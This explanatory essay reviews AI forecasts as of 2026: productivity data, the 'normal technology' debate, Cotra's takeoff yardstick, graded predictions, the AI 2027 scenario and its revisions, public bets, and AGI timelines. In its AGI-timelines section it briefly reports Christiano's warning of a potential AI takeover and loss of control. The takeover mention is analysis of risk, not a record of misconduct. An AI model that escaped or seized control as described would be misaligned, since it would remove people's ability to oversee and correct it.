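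### What has AI done to productivity?

Two ways of measuring adoption give very different impressions. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan cites research showing that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but that it was assisting with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The estimated gain in productivity was between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that each assisted hour became about a quarter more productive:

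0.5% × 25% = 0.125%, and 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%.

AI is much better now and people use it more. But suppose it assisted with 30% of working hours and still made each of those hours 25% more productive. Output per hour would rise by 7.5%. If this took five years, it would add about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would be a large increase but not a singularity. Explosive growth would require AI to do whole jobs by itself or keep making each hour of work much more productive.

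The clearest evidence from 2026 is about individual occupations. In a reply to an Anthropic chart of AI's share of research work, Narayanan says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that they release software only moderately faster and that it is unclear whether customers are better off. In his keynote, he added that there are more radiologists now, although Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that AI would soon make them unnecessary. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable, though AI translation was close to human quality years ago.

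These examples are evidence against sudden job losses, but they are not good measures of productivity. If scans get cheaper, doctors may order more of them, so the number of radiologists could grow even as each one produced far more than before. The historian Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is "boring even". That judgement is about how people use it today, so we can't infer from it what they would do with an AI that needed no supervision.

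### How Narayanan and Kapoor have answered the results of 2026

Their view of AI research has changed more than their view of the economy. In their 2025 guide they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Narayanan said that companies could achieve it in the lab, but he thought no lab achievement could suddenly put everybody out of work. He defended the "normal technology" framework "unless and until" some discontinuity made AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

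He says that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence are distinct, and that none of them implies any of the others. He thinks today's models are capable enough to transform the economy, and that even if they never improved, firms and regulators would gradually remove the obstacles to this over the next couple of decades.

As for superintelligence, he argues that a surprising number of tasks resemble weather forecasting, where chaos makes precise predictions a year ahead impossible for any intelligence. Some tasks certainly have such limits, but human experts may not be close to them. In 2026, for example, AI quickly solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

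Narayanan makes a better argument in his reply to the Anthropic chart, where he says that delegating a task to AI is not the same as automating the whole process around it. People may keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to describe precisely enough to hand over. They would then remain a bottleneck even if AI did every listed task. Narayanan wants to keep that bottleneck because it lets people stay in control.

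In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation to study such bottlenecks. They report that when they asked leading AI agents to conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They also criticise people who end the discussion of AI medicine by pointing out that clinical trials are slow, and would go on to ask whether simulations or better regulation could make trials faster. This makes their position more useful but less certain, because the pace of change then depends partly on what governments choose to do.

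### Could AI remove the bottlenecks too?

Unlike an electric motor, an AI might redesign the workplace around itself. It could write the software that connects it to a company's old systems, teach the staff to use it, and prepare the documents a regulator requires. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) objects that if a job still needs people, companies can pay some of them to record how they do it and train the next AI on the recordings.

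People's half of the ten-hour process would then shrink from five hours. Suppose AI's part is already instantaneous, and each year AI takes over half of what people still do. The process takes 5 hours, then 2.5, then 1.25, so output doubles every year instead of levelling off. As in AI research, this continues only if the human share keeps shrinking, and theahura sees no reason to expect any task to stay beyond AI's reach. That is plausible for many office tasks, but people may refuse to hand over others, such as deciding who should be legally responsible for a patient, even if AI does them well.

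*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models this argument mathematically. In its model, producing more goods generates more data, data makes machines more productive, and better machines increase output. More data or more machines alone would bring only limited growth, but together they can make output infinite in a finite time, even when the economy needs every kind of task and a surplus of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. Machines eventually become so productive at each task that none of the tasks requires people. Infinite output isn't realistic, but the model shows that today's bottlenecks don't guarantee slow growth for ever.

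Physical work is the harder part. AI would need robots to build power plants, mix chemicals and run experiments, and robots have repeatedly arrived later than forecasters expected, including on the battlefield. They may now be improving faster. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, who is sceptical of the shortest timelines, expects AI to control robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. Robots would need to be far more capable than that to build a chip factory.

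AI can also make a slow step more productive without speeding it up. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. If AI chose candidates so well that five in ten succeeded, the same trials would produce five times as many medicines, although none would reach patients sooner. Running a thousand ten-year trials at once won't give an answer in one year either, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

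Economists disagree about the overall effect on growth. The Google DeepMind paper reports that many growth models predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour. It also cites a 2023 review of 12 arguments on the question, which puts the chance of explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

### Cotra's yardstick

Two people who both expect AGI by 2028 can still imagine completely different worlds in 2030. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (February 2026), Ajeya Cotra proposes a way to make this disagreement precise. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress each calendar year would bring, measured at the average pace of those fields over roughly the past 20 years.

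People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for months while physical technology hardly changed, then invent in weeks or days what people would have needed centuries to develop. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI must first automate the physical industries that supply its chips and power, but that the world would still become unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff at all, and think AI might make research modestly faster or just prevent it from slowing down.

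The answer largely determines how much a lead in AI is worth:

| Years of progress per calendar year | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 10 | 5 years |
| 400 | 200 years |

A one-year lead in weapons technology would not let a country dictate terms to the rest of the world, but a 200-year lead probably would. The third row corresponds to a century of progress in a decade, which several AI researchers and executives have predicted.

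If physical experiments and construction now take up half the time in these fields, and AI makes only the thinking instantaneous, each year can bring at most two years of progress at today's pace. Ten years of progress per year would require the physical share to be no more than a tenth, and 400 would require no more than a quarter of one percent, unless AI makes the physical work much faster too. A fast takeoff therefore depends on AI needing extraordinarily few experiments or on robots doing them extraordinarily fast. The slow version needs neither, because factories that build more robots and chips can grow quickly without any step becoming instantaneous.

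### Three claims that people often treat as one

The philosopher Dan Williams separates the relevant claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), an essay published in November:

- **Imminent self-improvement:** within a few years AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically.
- **Imminent superintelligence:** this will quickly produce AI far better than the most capable people at virtually every intellectual task.
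- **Imminent transformation:** superintelligence will radically change the world very soon after it arrives.

A sceptic can accept that AI will be able to improve itself and still doubt that it will change the world quickly. Narayanan comes close to this position, since he thinks self-improvement is achievable in the lab but expects the economy to take decades to change. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, questions an earlier step, from self-improvement to superintelligence. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI, which would make experiments far easier, but he doubts that this would make the models "dramatically different in nature".

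The claims form a chain, so doubts about each of them multiply. Suppose somebody gives the first an 80% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 25% chance if both are true. The chance of all three is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 10%.

This person expects AI to automate AI research soon but still thinks a sudden transformation of the world is unlikely. Yet a 10% chance of the largest change in history would be reason enough to prepare for it. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, makes a similar point. He knows of no conclusive argument for their side, and he thinks their strongest objections are about how quickly and how far AI will advance, not about the direction.

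Some effects may also arrive long before AI has spread through the economy. Williams notes that AI systems have found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software this year. A hospital must test an AI and train its staff before relying on it, whereas a criminal who finds such a flaw can use it the same day. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička adds that people may react to what they expect AI to do, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of superintelligence could lead to mass protests, new laws or conflict between countries before anyone builds it, and any of these could speed up, slow or redirect AI's spread.

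## Whose forecasts have held up?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

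The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that "superforecaster" originally meant someone in the most accurate 2% of entrants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The institute regularly questions 60 superforecasters and more than 330 experts about AI. Todd joined this panel in August 2025, so he could score his own forecasts too.

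| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
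| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on both tests. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

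The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to such a problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with one of the few correct predictions. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

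AI researchers' forecasts have not always been so inaccurate. In an earlier survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts about right overall. Todd and most other forecasters have so far underestimated what AI can do and how much people will pay for it, but they were right that it would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

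### Why were most forecasts too slow?

Todd blames two mistakes for the errors in his own forecasts. One was that he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about threefold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. A forecast of fivefold growth will be well short if the faster trend continues.

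He also misread percentages. When a score is low and growing exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Four doublings would take a score from 2% to 32%, but someone who expects two extra points each time would predict only 10%.

Superforecasters probably had a further problem, which is that their usual caution suits most questions better than it suits AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

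| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This agrees with Todd's ranking of the two groups. But one general improvement in language models could produce all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

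The same superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, but less so than the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

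One group predicted 2025 quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. Half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on a software-fixing test and 20 points too low on a hacking test. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

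Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, there was also no link between accuracy on short-range questions and views about AI's long-term risks. Correctly predicting next year's test scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about AGI.

### Were company leaders only slightly too fast?

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally of well-known predictions, is much harsher. Only one of the five predictions it has settled came true, the forecast of a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The failures include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

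Much of the disagreement comes from how they score forecasts: the ledger counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd considers how late it was. By mid-2026 AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, so Amodei was wrong about the date, but not by much. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 was a worse miss. A year later, the best models still fail some visual puzzles that most people solve in a minute.

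Company leaders see new models first, which may explain why they forecast better than outsiders. They also need to attract investors and staff, which gives them a reason to choose early dates. The description "slightly" too fast fits only short forecasts. If something expected in six months takes 18, it arrives a year late, but a three-year forecast that was off by the same factor would be six years late.

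A simple hit rate also hides the direction of the errors. The State of AI Report, which makes about ten predictions a year and grades them publicly, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its forecasts from 2018 to 2025. The record is unusually honest, but without stated probabilities we can't tell whether 33 out of 69 is good. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a better design. It sets an easy task and a hard task in each of five categories, and gives AI an 80% chance of doing the easy one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the hard one. The forecasts were too cautious if AI does nearly all ten tasks, and too bold if it does hardly any.

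### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of these years, is a story that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Clumsy AI agents appear in 2025. In 2027 AI takes over programming and then research, and it becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which companies and countries keep racing and one in which they slow down.

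Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a similar scenario in 2021. It correctly anticipated American limits on chip exports, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. That gave his new forecast some credibility.

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, and their medians were somewhat later. Many readers mistook it for the date the authors expected. Suppose somebody gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of superintelligence by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median is the end of 2029.

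The mathematics behind the scenario was weaker than its presentation suggested. In one version of the model, an AI's time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time. The time needed for n doublings is then

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings are needed. Critics who examined the code noticed that the starting point therefore hardly mattered. Growing from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 *nanoseconds* takes about 52 doublings, yet only 45 months. An AI 60 billion times less capable would thus arrive just eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be more than 13 years.

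The original model also included no uncertainty about the 10% figure, although that figure largely determined the date. The forecasters had plausible reasons to expect each doubling to be easier than the last, but those reasons did not imply that particular curve or number. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model.

Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, made a similar complaint about the later part of the scenario. It includes a guess that people would need 19 years of research to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a far better one. It then assumes that AI would do this research 25 times as fast, which cuts the time to months. Lunt objected that both numbers were intuitions and that combining them mathematically did not make them more reliable.

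### How the authors graded themselves

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, could check them. In February 2026, they estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take 37 months at 65% of the scenario's speed and 32 months at 75%.

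Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was predicted to reach 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%.

The grade also depends on how it is calculated. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them into categories gives 75% rather than 65%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of their published curve. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error. Overall, the scenario was too fast, but it was much closer than most forecasts made at the time.

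### Four sets of dates in one year

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. The table gives their median dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
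| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some of the April change came from METR's new measurements and some from impressions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and therefore lowered, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this alone makes the date about six months earlier.

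In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling every five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, which gives

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

or May 2028. If the speed-up were really 1.3, the date would be February 2029. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, it would be November 2027. Nobody has measured either quantity well.

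The new method, the time-horizon method and a third based on revenue gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the authors had chosen the inputs to all three, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They admitted that even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028.

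One of their methods was to keep only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but it treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose METR's methods would report such a large effect 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Someone who had given it a 4% chance should then raise that to

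(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 14%.

The surprise probably shows that the model was wrong, so its 4% should no longer count for much. But that is also a reason to distrust the dates the same model produces after filtering. Simpler extrapolations in the update gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Forecasters can reasonably change their forecasts, and one who ignored the events of 2026 would deserve less trust. But good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they expect to choose an earlier date next month, they should choose it now. Mowshowitz thinks many people broke this rule, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months before METR confirmed it. Tadepalli sees the opposite mistake and calls people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric".

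The repeated revisions therefore show that these models are useful for working out what an assumption implies, but can't predict a date to within a year or two. In August, Lifland's own 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Which sceptics have already been wrong?

Sceptics have also made bets, and some have lost. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus), in which Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026. At those odds, Remmelt needed the chance of a crash to be above one in six to expect a profit. A crash was defined as at least two of three things: yearly revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, yearly revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and a quarter in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below $8.5 billion. Both AI companies are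 now far above their thresholds, so Remmelt has lost the bet whatever happens to Nvidia.

Another bet against rapid progress ran until the end of 2025. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, the sceptical side would win if no more than one item on a list came true. The list included a high score on MATH and a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, both of which AI achieved, although the exact rules left room for argument. The sceptics had a much stronger case on the physical tasks, which included a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at nearly human speed, and Tesla cars that made fewer than one major mistake in 100,000 miles.

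Some superforecasters doubted that AI would soon match them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who thought "the last bit of improvement is going to be brutally hard for AI". In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its test. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says AI is now close to competing with the best human forecasters, a year after he wrote that it could not. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but he publicly withdrew his own prediction.

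### Predictions that aren't due yet

The best-known open bet is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, such as turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage therefore needed to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile:

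20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.91.

Forecasters on the public website Metaculus thought this far too confident. Early in the bet, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. In the summer of 2026, Marcus counted no more than two of the tasks as done in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He is not a neutral judge, and he made that count before the autumn's mathematical results, but AI would still have to do many more of the tasks within a year for Brundage to win.

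In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a larger bet against his forecast of AGI by 2029. He did not accept, and the date is still three years away.

Lunt's predictions also run to the end of 2027, so those that say something won't happen can't be confirmed until then, though they can fail sooner. He said AI would generate no important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", which mathematical results from 2026 have already made very hard to defend. He also expected broad agreement that language models had reached a plateau, which now looks unlikely. His predictions that useful humanoid robots won't appear and that AI won't fully automate AI research are still open. His prediction that "nothing particularly scary happens" is too vague to score, because people would disagree about what counts as scary.

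The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every New Year since. Many of them name a year before which something won't happen, so they can be wrong only if it happens sooner. For example, he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo has offered roughly that in San Francisco since 2024, so Brooks was too pessimistic, unless Waymo doesn't count because its cars sometimes get help from remote staff.

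Other sceptics, posting on AI risk forums in 2025, said flatly that there would be no AGI at the start of 2030. That can't be scored yet, but one common reason for it, that models were improving only slowly, has turned out to be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed. Sceptics who give such low odds gain little each time nothing happens and lose a lot if they are wrong once. If Bostrom does say it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only slightly more than the experts, 99% against 91%.

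### When do people expect AGI now?

Current dates range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because they refer to different things.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses one of the lowest thresholds for AGI. His "minimal AGI" can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can, but need not match the best of them. In November 2026, he provisionally put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has been unusually consistent, since he already gave human-level AI even odds of arriving by 2028 in a 2011 interview.

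Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he suggests is whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he expects AGI in two to three years, around 2028 or 2029.

Paul Christiano, who argued against Yudkowsky that progress would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months and wants companies to pause. Christiano is warning about losing control rather than giving a date for AGI, and a "potential" takeover can't be scored unless he gives a probability. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He adds that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence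 by 2030.

Marcus doesn't expect superintelligence this decade. Epoch AI says that Ege Erdil, an economist of AI and co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades.

Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expect a long wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as a person.

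The same panel's forecast for a nearer milestone may already be too slow. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. During the survey, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes at that success rate for Claude Mythos Preview. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings away, so AI would get there in early 2027 even at the old pace of seven months per doubling. The 2050 forecast could still be right, because an AI that is excellent at software could fall short in many other occupations.

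The 2050 date is also easy to misread. The question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which adds a delay if people are slow to accept it. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report after readers noticed that it had confused what panellists believed with what they thought the panel would say. The 2050 median assumes that such agreement comes before 2100, to which experts gave an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.
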